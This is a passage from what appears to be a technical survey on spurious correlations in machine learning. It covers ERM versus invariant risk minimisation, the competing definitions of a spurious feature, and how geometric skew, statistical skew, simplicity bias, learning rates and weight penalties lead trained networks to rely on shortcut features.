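| Colour and label share a hidden cause | 65.2 | 67.6 | 65.6 | 44.9 |
| Mixture of effect and hidden cause | 65.4 | 59.7 | 67.0 | 32.8 |

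Sixty times as much data removed most of ERM's error in the covariate-shift version but hardly any in the other three versions. IRM improved in all four, although its 44.9% error in the version with a hidden cause is only a little better than guessing.

When colour is an effect of the label, ERM would do even worse if it reached $f^*$. In the pooled training data, colour matches the label in 85% of cases, while the digit matches it in 75% because a random quarter of the labels are wrong. The classifier with the fewest training errors therefore predicts from colour when the two disagree. Its error rate would be 15% on the training distribution and 90% in the test environment, so the networks with 72% test error had not fully converged on it.

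A permanent bias can also be small. Ahuja and colleagues ran regression versions of the same comparison and measured the squared distance between the fitted coefficients and the stable ones. With a hidden common cause, ERM's distance fell from 1.48 with 50 examples to 0.07 with 2,000, the same as IRM's. ERM still converges to slightly wrong coefficients in that case, but the error is small enough that IRM has no visible advantage.

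The phrase "rich enough" in the premise rules out a different kind of failure. Suppose that $Y = X^2$ and the model class contains only straight lines. The best line for training inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a slope of 1, but the best line for inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2 has a slope of 3. ERM trained on the first range would fail on the second, even though the only input is a cause of the target and the relation never changed. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, similarly warn that learning from small samples may favour simple functions that fit well where the training inputs are dense and badly elsewhere.

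### Premise 2: the best predictor uses whatever adds information

Let $X_1$ now stand for all the stable features and $X_2$ for another feature. Under squared error the best predictor is the conditional expectation, and leaving $X_2$ out raises the risk by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1, X_2] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]\big)^2\Big]$$

An average of squares can't be negative, and this one is zero only if $X_2$ never changes the expected target once $X_1$ is known. Otherwise the best predictor uses $X_2$, whether $X_2$ is a cause, an effect or an accident of data collection.

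A feature can correlate with the target without adding information in this sense. If the thermometer measured the heater setting instead of the room, its readings would still correlate with the temperature, but they would add nothing to the heater setting, and least squares would give them no weight. A feature can also add information without correlating with the target. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of language to show that a feature can be uncorrelated with a label even when changing the feature would change the label, and can be correlated with a label that would not change. He adds that nearly every feature of a text has some correlation with the label, so we cannot predict what will go wrong from a list of correlations.

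Whether a classifier learns to use a spurious feature also depends on the loss. If a background raises the probability of "cow" from 0.7 to 0.9, a classifier that only has to name the likelier animal gives the same answer with or without it, but using the background lowers the loss of a classifier trained to predict the probability itself.

The important exception is a target that the stable features determine completely. If the animal's shape determines whether the label is "cow", the background adds no information and the expression above is zero. Arjovsky and colleagues discuss this case in a dialogue between two students at the end of their paper. One student lists the assumptions behind ERM's good record: the training and test data come from the same distribution, the capacity of the model class becomes small relative to the number of examples, and, for ERM to reach zero test error,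 the class contains a predictor that makes no errors.

The assumption about distributions is false whenever the new environment differs from the pooled training data. The assumption about capacity is doubtful for neural networks, which often have at least as many parameters as training examples. Many settings of the weights then fit the training data perfectly, and performance in the new environment depends on which one training finds.

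The zero-error assumption is the exception just described. The other student points out that if some predictor is right about every case in every environment, seeking zero training error is a sensible way to look for it. He adds that this could take data from many environments.

*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) uses a slightly broader criterion. It calls the stable features fully informative if the rest of the input adds no further information about the target, even when some random noise in the target remains, and partially informative otherwise. It also lists classification with fully informative features among the problems where both ERM and IRM can fail. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, found that trained classifiers use a spurious feature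 even on easy tasks where the stable one predicts every label. The exception therefore describes what $f^*$ needs, but a trained classifier may still use the spurious feature.

The coloured digits show how much depends on this exception. Colour is as strongly associated with the label in the covariate-shift version as in the version where it is an effect of the label (90%, 80% and 10% in both). The covariate-shift version has no wrong labels, however, so the digit determines the label. Ahuja and colleagues give a formula for the probability of each label in that version, given the digit and the colour. If a quarter of its labels were wrong and the selection acted on those noisy labels, a red 8 would have the label "high" with probability 0.25, 0.43 and 0.96 in the three environments, exactly as in the version where colour is an effect. The two datasets would then have the same distribution,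 and ERM would fail equally on both. ERM therefore succeeds on the original covariate-shift version because the labels are clean, and the causal story behind the colours makes no difference.

The digit predicts the label better than colour does as long as the fraction $\eta$ of wrong labels is below 15%, the rate at which colour and label disagree in the pooled training data. At 14%, the classifier with the fewest training errors uses the digit and has an error rate of 14% in every environment. At 16%, it uses colour, and its error rate is 15% in training and 90% in the test environment. Predicted probabilities change more gradually, so colour affects them well below the 15% threshold. With 5% wrong labels, the best estimate of the probability that a red 8 is "high" is already 0.77, compared with 0.95 from the digit alone.

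Clean labels may also explain a result that seems to contradict premise 1. In the coloured-digit test of *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), ERM's accuracy in the new environment was 13 points below that of a model trained on greyscale pictures when both had 500 examples, and 3 points below when both had 2,000. The greyscale model reached 93% accuracy, so the digit nearly determined the label, and colour could improve predictions little with enough examples.

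### Premise 3: what makes a correlation spurious

Researchers agree that some correlations are spurious but not on what the word means. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, went through 287 papers on the subject. In 44% of them a correlation is spurious because it fails to generalise, and in 36% because it is irrelevant to the task. Only 4% rely on the usual definition in statistics, where a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. (A paper could fall under several headings.)

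Three of the definitions in use are precise enough to compare:

- A feature is spurious if it is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it.
- A feature is spurious if its relation to the target differs between environments. Arjovsky and colleagues put this in terms of expectations: nobody expects the correlation to hold in future as it did in the past.
- A feature is spurious if the predictor with the lowest worst-case risk ignores it, which is how Nagarajan and colleagues define the term.

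The table applies them to a symptom that accompanies a disease everywhere, a cause whose effect differs by region, and the background of a picture that annotators have labelled.

| Feature | Spurious because not a cause? | Spurious because unstable? | Spurious because the best worst-case predictor ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom | Yes | Only if the disease is more common in some places | No, unless some environment disrupts the symptom |
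| Cause with a regional effect | No | Yes | Only if positive and negative effects balance |
| Background of a labelled picture | Yes, if annotators ignore it | Yes, if cows and grass go together more in some places | Yes, if the animal settles the label |

A disease causes its symptoms, so a doctor who diagnoses from symptoms infers a cause from its effects. Schölkopf and colleagues call this anticausal prediction, and they call prediction from cause to effect causal. Their main assumption is that the mechanism that turns a cause into an effect doesn't depend on how often each cause occurs. If $X$ causes $Y$, the mechanism is $P(Y \mid X)$, and there is no particular reason for it to change when $P(X)$ does. They give the example of splicing, the step in which cells cut and rejoin the copies of their genes. The basic machinery may be much the same across species with quite different genomes,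 so a model that predicts splicing from the genetic sequence in one species could also work for another.

In the anticausal case the mechanism is $P(X \mid Y)$, and the quantity that a predictor needs comes from Bayes' rule:

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \mid Y)\,P(Y)}{P(X)}$$

The probability of the label given the feature changes whenever $P(Y)$ does, even if the probability of the feature given the label stays fixed. Suppose that in every clinic, 90% of people with a disease have a certain symptom, as do 10% of everyone else. In a general practice where 1% of patients have the disease, only 8% of those with the symptom are ill. In a specialist clinic where half of the patients have the disease, the figure is 90%.

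Ignoring the symptom would still be a mistake. A rule that diagnoses everyone who has it misdiagnoses 10% of patients in both places, and no rule based on the symptom can do better in the specialist clinic, so this rule has the lowest worst-case risk. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (Wang and Veitch, 2022) reaches a general version of this conclusion. In anticausal problems, usually no single predictor is optimal in every environment, because the base rates differ. But a predictor that uses only the undisturbed effects of the target is close to optimal in each environment if the base rates differ only slightly.

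Some writers narrow the causal definition to avoid calling symptoms spurious. *Spawrious* (2023), a test set for image classifiers, counts a feature as non-causal only if it neither causes the class nor results from it. This would also exempt the thermometer, even though relying on it leads to large errors when it breaks. Bell and Wang give an example that remains spurious even under the narrower definition. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other, yet one could reliably predict the tide from the brightness for years.

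The reverse case is a cause whose effect varies by region. Extra rain might raise crop yields in a dry region and lower them in a wet one. Rain affects yields in both places, so the relationship isn't spurious in the statistical sense, but a predictor trained in the dry region will fail in the wet one. Machlanski and colleagues found something similar in census data on income. Place of birth and race, which an earlier study had classed as causes of income, were among the features whose relationship with income shifted most. They suspect that the classification was wrong or that hidden variables were responsible.

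The coefficient that the best worst-case predictor gives such a cause depends on the range of the cause's effects. If one more unit of rain adds between 0.5 and 2 units of yield, depending on the region, the safest coefficient is the midpoint, 1.25. If the effect lies anywhere from −1 to 1, the safest coefficient is 0, so a genuine cause of the target is spurious under the worst-case definition.

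Researchers disagree about whether image labels are causal or anticausal, but their views are compatible because one concerns the writer's intention and the other the reader's judgement. Schölkopf and colleagues treat handwritten digits as anticausal, since a person intends to write a 7 and that intention produces the picture. *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) recalls that many classifiers seemed to be solving problems of this type. A student in Arjovsky and colleagues' dialogue argues instead that most image classifiers learn to predict labels from people who looked at the picture, so the pixels cause the label. If annotators everywhere label in the same way and nearly always agree, $P(Y \mid X)$ is stable and ERM has a good chance of succeeding. The student's argument doesn't apply to an X-ray labelled with a biopsy result, since nobody produced that label by looking at the image.

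The background of an ordinary photograph is spurious on all three definitions if annotators look only at the animal. The definitions can disagree when the photograph shows a blurred brown shape in a field. An annotator may write "cow" because of the field, which makes the background one of the causes of the label. The link is also stable if annotators in other countries reason the same way, so a model meant to predict labels should use it. But the shape might be a horse, and someone who wanted to know which animal was in the field would still call the reliance on grass spurious.

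*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds the same split in text. Some features that researchers call spurious are irrelevant to the label. But the label does depend on others, possibly including the word "not" when the task is to spot contradictions, and a model that ignored these features would make new mistakes. According to *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021), the analyst has to judge whether a dependence is spurious for each application.

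The argument about ERM relies on the instability definition, because premise 3 needs a relation that changes, whether or not it was causal to begin with. The worst-case definition would be a poor substitute because it assumes much of what premise 4 is supposed to establish. If the safest predictor ignores a feature, that already implies the feature can do more harm than good. Causal knowledge is still useful as a reason to expect that one relation will hold and another won't.

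Besides effects of the target, two common sources of unstable relations are hidden common causes and selection. Wang and Veitch describe a system that 11 clinics in Thailand used to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Lighting and camera condition varied between clinics. If staff in some clinics leave the lights on for patients with poor eyesight, the brightness of a photograph will be associated with the disease there, and how strongly will depend on local habits. Selection occurs when a dataset includes only some of the cases. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* mentions a collection limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If a film's genre and quality both affect how many people review it, the two can be correlated within the collection and unrelated outside it.

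### Premise 4: the change has to cost more than the feature gained

An unstable relation can weaken, disappear or reverse, with different consequences. In the coloured-digit data, where 25% of the labels are wrong, a classifier that uses the digit's shape is right 75% of the time in every environment. A classifier that uses colour is right as often as colour and label agree. In the pooled training data that is 85% of the time, 10 percentage points more than the shape classifier.

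If colour and label agree in only 78% of cases in the new environment, the association has weakened, but colour still predicts the label better than the digit does. Below 75%, the digit is the better predictor. If the association vanishes, the colour classifier is 50% accurate, 25 points below the digit. If it reverses, so that colour and label agree in 10% of cases, the gap is 65 points. As with the reversed thermometer, colour is still informative, and predicting the opposite label from the one it suggests would be right 90% of the time.

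When the association vanishes, premise 4 follows from the mathematics of premise 2. If $X_2$ adds nothing in the new environment and the stable features relate to the target as before, then $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_1]$ is the best predictor there under squared error, and any predictor that differs from it has a higher risk. When the association only weakens, premise 4 has to be tested by measurement, because which predictor is better depends on how much of the original gain is left. In the linear example, the thermometer had to lose about 70% of its sensitivity before the causal rule became better. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports that methods designed for new environments significantly beat ERM on medical data only when the artificial correlation was extreme.

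The conclusion therefore depends on which environments count, and Bell and Wang found that researchers rarely specify them. A phrase such as "natural shifts" doesn't identify them, since it could mean photographs from another city or from another continent.

*Anchor regression* (Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues, 2018) uses variables that disturb a system from outside, such as a label for where the data come from. The method selects the linear predictor with the lowest worst-case squared error over disturbances up to a chosen size, which *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) expresses as a parameter $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the solution is ordinary least squares, which is ERM with linear rules. As $\gamma$ grows without limit, the solution approaches two-stage least squares, a standard method for estimating causal coefficients.

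ERM and the causal rule can both be optimal in the worst case, but for different sets of environments. *Regularizing towards Causal Invariance* (2021) points out that least squares also has a robustness guarantee, which covers disturbances about as large as those in the training data. The guarantee assumes that disturbances add to the values of the variables and leave the equations between them intact, so it does not cover a thermometer that starts to run backwards.

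The set of environments affects test results in the same way. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) starts with three sets of coloured digits, two in which colour mostly agrees with the label and one in which it mostly disagrees. Standard methods did well on the first two and badly on the reversed one. Adding another set in which colour mostly agrees with the label left the worst result far from the median. Adding a second reversed set instead brought the worst result much closer to the median, presumably because training could then include a reversed set.

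Even when everyone agrees on the environments, average and worst-case risk can rank predictors differently, as they did for the ten hospitals. If the coloured digits came from ten equally likely environments, nine with the training pool's 85% agreement between colour and label and one with 10%, the colour classifier would be right 77.5% of the time on average and the digit classifier 75%. In the reversed environment, their accuracies would be 10% and 75%, so the digit classifier would have the better worst case. With two reversed environments out of ten, the colour classifier's average would drop to 70%, and the digit classifier would be better on both measures. The two averages are equal when about 13% of environments are reversed, but nobody can estimate how often reversals occur from training data in which colour never reverses.

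## Why training uses a spurious feature when a stable one would suffice

Networks trained to classify animals use the background even when the animal's shape alone determines the label. Many predictors fit such data perfectly, so the explanation must lie in how training selects among them.

Nagarajan and colleagues point out that earlier explanations all assumed either that the stable feature only partly predicted the target, as in the thermometer example, or that the spurious feature was simpler to learn. They looked for failures in tasks where neither was true.

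### A task that should be easy

The label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the input consists of stable features $x_{\text{inv}}$ and a spurious feature $x_{\text{sp}}$. A task counts as easy if it meets five conditions:

1. The stable features determine the label in every environment.
2. The stable features have the same distribution in every environment.
3. Among examples with the same label, the spurious feature is independent of the stable ones. Knowing a camel's background doesn't help anyone guess its exact shape.
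4. In training, the spurious feature takes only two values, $+B$ and $-B$, like green and beige.
5. The stable and spurious features reach the classifier as separate inputs.

Each condition rules out a different cause of failure. For example, condition 2 is violated if the true boundary between the classes lies at −0.5 on the stable feature but every training example lies at ±2 or ±3. A classifier that puts its boundary at 0, halfway between the classes, makes no training errors. If the positive examples in a new environment lie at −0.4, the classifier gets all of them wrong, even though no spurious feature is involved.

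In the simplest easy task, $x_{\text{inv}} = y$, and the spurious feature is $yB$ with probability $p$ and $-yB$ otherwise. The training data then lie on four points, which correspond to cows on grass and camels on sand (the majority group) and cows on sand and camels on grass (the minority group).

A linear classifier computes a score $w_{\text{inv}} x_{\text{inv}} + w_{\text{sp}} x_{\text{sp}} + b$ and predicts its sign. The maximum-margin classifier has the weights with the smallest Euclidean norm among linear classifiers whose score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least 1 on every training example. Its boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest examples. Gradient descent on the logistic loss, the usual way to train a classifier, approaches the maximum-margin classifier under some conditions if it runs long enough on linearly separable data.

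For the four points, with $b = 0$, the requirements are

$$w_{\text{inv}} + B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \ \text{(majority)}, \qquad w_{\text{inv}} - B\,w_{\text{sp}} \ge 1 \ \text{(minority)}$$

The smallest weights that satisfy both constraints are $w_{\text{inv}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{sp}} = 0$. A positive $w_{\text{sp}}$ would increase the margin for the majority but reduce it by the same amount for the minority, so $w_{\text{inv}}$ would have to rise to compensate. The number of examples at each point doesn't affect the solution, so the classifier doesn't use the background even if 99.9% of the cows stand on grass. This simplified version of the cow-and-camel problem therefore doesn't reproduce the failure.

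### Geometric skew

The four points leave out the variation between animals of the same kind. Some cows are harder to tell from camels than others, and a classifier needs larger weights to get the hard ones right by the required margin. Nagarajan and colleagues turned images of handwritten digits into enough random features for a linear rule to separate the classes, then measured the norm of the weights of the maximum-margin classifier that used only the digit. The norm grew with the number of training examples. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more of the rare, hard cases, but they don't prove that the norm must grow.

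The minority group is small, so it takes much smaller weights to fit the minority than to fit the whole training set. This difference is the geometric skew. Let $\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}$ be the smallest weights on the stable features that classify every training example with a margin of 1, let $\mathbf{w}_{\min}$ be the smallest that do so for the minority alone, and let $r = \|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\| / \|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$. With $B = 1$, using the spurious feature is cheaper for the following reasons:

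1. A classifier that uses only the stable features needs weights of norm $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$.
2. Giving the spurious feature a weight of 1 provides every majority example with the required margin at once.
3. The same weight gives every minority example a margin of −1. The stable features have to add 2 to bring it up to 1, which takes weights of norm $2\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|$.
4. The combined norm is $\sqrt{1 + 4\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|^2}$, which is smaller than $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$ if the skew is large.

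If $\|\mathbf{w}_{\text{all}}\|$ is 25 and $\|\mathbf{w}_{\min}\|$ is 1, the combination has a norm of 2.24. (Step 3 assumes that the weights fitted to the minority don't push any majority example to the wrong side.)

The simplified form of Nagarajan and colleagues' theorem says that, in any easy task with $B = 1$,

$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_{\text{sp}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

The spurious weight $w_{\text{sp}}$ is at least 0.6 when $r = 0.04$ and at most 0.25 when $r = 0.8$. Reversing the spurious feature lowers an example's margin by $2w_{\text{sp}}$. If the margin was 1, a weight of 0.6 lowers it to −0.2, so the example is misclassified, while a weight of 0.25 lowers it only to 0.5.

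The bounds are deliberately loose. For an exact answer, take a single stable feature, with the hardest majority examples at $\pm r$ and the hardest minority examples at $\pm 1$. The maximum-margin weights are then

$$w_{\text{inv}} = \frac{2}{1+r}, \qquad w_{\text{sp}} = \frac{1-r}{1+r}$$

The last column of the table gives the margin on an example that is as hard as the hardest majority example but has its background reversed.

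| $r$ | Lower bound on $w_{\text{sp}}$ | Upper bound | Exact $w_{\text{sp}}$ here | Margin after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 24 | 0.92 | −0.85 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0.5 | none | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | none | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.78 |

In this example the classifier gets the reversed case wrong whenever $r$ is below one third.

This can happen even if the minority animals are no easier to classify than the rest. Under condition 3 both groups have the same mix of shapes, but a smaller group is less likely to include a hard one. As the correlation gets stronger, the minority shrinks, $r$ falls and the spurious weight rises. The digit experiment followed this pattern. When Nagarajan and colleagues reversed the spurious feature in every test example, the maximum-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the share of training examples in which that feature agreed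 with the label rose from 50% to 100%.

The theorem covers only linear classifiers, and for neural networks the argument is an analogy. Still, it led them to a failure in a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs. They tinted most of the pictures blue and a few green, regardless of the animal, and the network's accuracy fell by 20% or more when all the test pictures were green. They trace the fall to a correlation that nobody would see by eye, between the label and one component of the difference between two colour channels.

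### Statistical skew

The four-point dataset has no geometric skew, so enough training would make the spurious weight negligible compared with the stable one. But real training stops after a finite time. Suppose gradient descent starts from zero weights, with $B = 1$ and the exponential loss $e^{-y \cdot \text{score}}$, which behaves much like the logistic loss.

At the start, every example has the same loss, and the weights move in the direction of the average of $y$ times the input. This average is 1 for the stable feature and $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ for the spurious one. With $p = 0.9$, the spurious weight initially grows 80% as fast as the stable weight, even though the stable feature always matches the label.

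As $w_{\text{sp}}$ grows, the loss on majority examples falls relative to the loss on minority examples. The spurious weight stops growing when the two groups push on it equally hard:

$$p\,e^{-w_{\text{sp}}} = (1-p)\,e^{w_{\text{sp}}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w_{\text{sp}} = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For $p = 0.9$ this is 1.10. The spurious weight stays at that level while its share of the score shrinks, because $w_{\text{inv}}$ keeps growing. But the gradient shrinks exponentially as the fit improves, so $w_{\text{inv}}$ grows only like $\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. The ratio of the spurious weight to the stable weight is about 0.17 at $t = 1{,}000$ and still 0.08 at $t = 1{,}000{,}000$. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that this ratio decays like $1/\ln t$ in every easy task without geometric skew, and that it decays more slowly for larger $p$.

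This leftover weight never causes an error on the four points when the background is merely reversed, because $w_{\text{inv}}$ is always the larger weight. At $t = 1{,}000$, the spurious feature would need to be almost six times its training size to change a prediction. The leftover weight can cause errors when the spurious signal is stronger than in training or the stable one is weaker.

To separate this effect from geometric skew in neural networks, they made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. Then they duplicated the agreeing copy until it outnumbered the other by 10 to 1. Duplication puts no data in new positions, so the maximum-margin classifier stays the same. Networks trained on the 10:1 data were still less robust to changes in the spurious feature's strength and correlation than networks trained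 on the balanced data. This held for a simple network on digits and a larger one on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles.

A feature's strength matters as well as how often it agrees with the label. In the linearised network that *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses, the spurious feature grows faster at first if its strength multiplied by $2\alpha - 1$ exceeds the stable feature's strength, where $\alpha$ is the majority's share of the data. With a 95% majority, a spurious feature a little over 11% stronger than the stable one is enough.

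### When the shortcut is also simpler

Outside these deliberately easy tasks, the spurious feature is often easier to learn. A patch of green takes less processing to detect than the outline of a cow. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to learn simple functions when more complicated ones would fit the data equally well.

Shah and colleagues (2020) demonstrated an extreme case using images that each joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but the trained networks' predictions depended entirely on the digit and didn't change when the photograph was replaced. Using larger networks, regularisation or combinations of several networks didn't change this. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the experiment and finds that the photograph is represented in the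 strongest components of what such networks learn, so a network can apparently represent a feature that has no influence on its predictions.

Arjovsky and colleagues give a regression example in their closing dialogue. The target is $Y = 10^6\,\alpha_1^\top X_1$, and the spurious input is $X_2 = 10^6\, Y \alpha_2 e$, where $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ have length 1 and $e$ is 1 or 10 depending on the environment. There are $n$ examples and $2n$ input coordinates, so many rules fit the data exactly, and standard methods find one with small weights. Predicting from the cause $X_1$ requires weights of norm $10^6$, while in the environment with $e = 1$ the weights on the effect $X_2$ need a norm of only $10^{-6}$, a trillionth as large. The example works most clearly within one environment, because the weights on $X_2$ must be ten times smaller when $e = 10$, so no single rule based on $X_2$ alone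 fits both environments.

If simple rules have an advantage, the amount of data should affect which feature a network uses. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, model training as a search for the shortest description of the data. The total length is the number of bits needed to describe the rule plus the number needed to record the labels given the rule. With $N$ examples, a learner of this kind minimises

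$$L(\text{rule}) + N \times (\text{extra bits per label})$$

Suppose a rule based on shape takes 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule based on colour but saves half a bit per label. Colour gives the shorter total description up to 20,000 examples, and shape gives the shorter one beyond that. A more complicated rule might combine shape with watermarks that reveal which environment a picture came from. If this rule takes another 50,000 bits to describe and saves a further tenth of a bit per label, it gives the shortest total beyond 500,000 examples, and the predictor becomes unreliable again in new environments.

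Marty and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with colours and memorisable watermarks, and the networks used features in the order the theory predicts. Simplicity bias can therefore also protect a predictor by delaying its use of complicated clues about the environment. More data replaces the colour rule only if shape is the better predictor in the pooled training data. Shape was not the better predictor in the previous section's coloured digits, where a quarter of the labels were wrong.

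### A proof for a small neural network

In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) follow a nonlinear network as it trains with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples. Every input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither value alone helps predict the label, so no linear rule can replace XOR. The third value is the shortcut, which agrees with the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of examples. The remaining values are noise.

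Each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut very quickly takes the same sign as the unit's output weight, and the shortcut weights then grow exponentially. The weights that encode XOR grow at a similar proportional rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Once the shortcut classifies the majority group confidently, those examples produce hardly any gradient. The XOR weights then almost stop growing, although the network still misclassifies the minority group.

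As $d$ increases, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority group and 0% on the minority group. This happens even with roughly as many training examples as would be enough to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The proof requires the minority share $\lambda$ to shrink faster than $1/\ln d$, which makes the correlation extreme.

With a fixed minority share the outlook is better. In simulations with $d = 100$ and a large enough $\lambda$, the shortcut weights overshot and fell back, several hidden units picked up XOR, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. It still kept the shortcut in other hidden units. For an idealised network with one hidden unit, LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long XOR takes to overtake the shortcut:

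$$\tau = \frac{\ln(\sqrt{\gamma}/w_0)}{2\lambda(1-\lambda)\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \ln\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$$

Here $w_0$ is the starting weight on XOR and $\gamma$ is the log-odds from the four-point dataset. With $w_0 = 0.01$, the time is about 13 for a 10% minority, 59 for 1% and 404 for 0.1%.

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) seems to conflict with LaBonte and Muthukumar's result. In its model, gradient descent on the full dataset favours shortcuts, while SGD on small batches favours stable features because its updates are noisy. Their proof needs batches large enough to keep that noise small, so the two results may apply at different noise levels.

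### Learning rates and optimisers

The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, also affects which feature a network uses. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) found that higher learning rates reduced networks' reliance on spurious features in synthetic data, altered images of digits, altered photographs, and photographs of faces. Most of the networks reached zero training error, so early stopping doesn't explain the difference.

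Their explanation begins with a network that has learned the shortcut and therefore misclassifies the minority group. A large learning rate makes the weights and scores grow quickly, so the network becomes confidently wrong about the minority. Suppose the minority is 2.5% of the data and the shortcut gives every example a score of size $k$. Under the logistic loss, the minority accounts for about 10% of the total loss at $k = 1$ and about 95% at $k = 5$. Training then acts as if the minority examples had much more weight, and the large updates break up the parts of the network that rely on the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the minority examples.

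The evidence for this account is mostly correlational. Networks in which the minority's share of the loss peaked higher did better on test data without the spurious correlation. Large learning rates performed at least as well as changes to batch size, momentum or weight penalties. But training eventually breaks down if the learning rate is raised too far, and Barsbey and colleagues say they don't have a full explanation.

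The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates, also affects which feature a network uses. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), a small network learned to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2 while a coloured patch in the corner also indicated the answer. When the colours were swapped at test time, accuracy was 66.6% after training with SGD and 86% after training with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. The SGD network's predictions also matched a linear classifier's more often, which is consistent with its having learned a simpler function.

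That doesn't make SGD the worse choice in general. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compared it with Muon, a newer optimiser that equalises the size of updates in different directions. They marked each handwritten digit with one pixel whose position identified the digit. SGD learned the digit's shape and the pixel's position one after the other, starting with the stronger feature, while Muon learned both at once. On digits without the pixel, SGD was more accurate than Muon if the training pixel had been faint, because shape was then the stronger feature, but less accurate if it had been bright.

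These differences also limit the argument from geometric skew, which assumes that training approaches the maximum-margin classifier in the Euclidean norm. According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Adam's tendency to maximise a margin depends on how the learning rate changes during training, and no single measure of weight size describes all of its solutions. A network trained with Adam may still favour the shortcut, but the bounds on $w_{\text{sp}}$ don't apply to it.

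### Regularisation and model size

A common form of regularisation adds a penalty, $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights, to the training loss (this $\lambda$ is unrelated to the minority share above). This penalty can encourage a network to use unnecessary features. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* studies targets that depend only on the stable features and noise. When there are more examples than inputs, linear regression relies on the spurious features on average with the penalty, but not without it.

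An example with two inputs shows why. Suppose the target equals the stable input, both inputs have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the data are unlimited. The weights are then as follows.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Weight on stable input | Weight on spurious input |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

The stable and spurious inputs are nearly interchangeable, so splitting a weight between them lowers the sum of squared weights. A very large penalty shrinks the spurious weight again, but it also shrinks every other weight and ruins the predictions. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* proves that, under certain conditions, the penalty with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in the range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still rising as the penalty grows. Someone who tunes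 the penalty on held-out training data will therefore get a model that relies on them to some extent.

Very large models can behave as if they were trained with a penalty even when none was added. The same work proves this for a network whose first layer is random and fixed, with many more parameters than training examples. The network's predictions match those of linear regression with a penalty proportional to the number of inputs divided by the number of examples. More data lowers this hidden penalty, but once the model is very large, adding parameters hardly changes it. The penalty also depends strongly on the activation function, the nonlinear step inside the network. Tanh, a common choice, gave a hidden penalty of about 0.05 and clear reliance on the spurious features, while a nearly linear function gave 0.005 and almost no reliance on them.

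This result doesn't show that weight penalties always make networks worse. A large network relies on spurious features even without an explicit penalty, and Barsbey and colleagues found that adding a weight penalty to a high learning rate could improve matters further.

### A gap without spurious correlations

Some errors in new environments do not come from shortcuts. In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a dataset from which they removed all conceivable spurious correlations between interpretable factors. Their classifiers still did worse on new environments than on data like the training data.

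One possible reason for the gap is that some correlations involve no factor people would name, like the colour-channel difference in the tinted cats and dogs. But the gap may also have causes other than correlation. Balancing the training set can make background and label independent without adding the kinds of background it lacks. The stable features can also change, for instance if more of the animals in the new pictures are half hidden behind trees, which would violate condition 2. A fall in accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that a network relied on a spurious feature. Showing this requires a test that changes only that feature.

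## Failures measured in trained models

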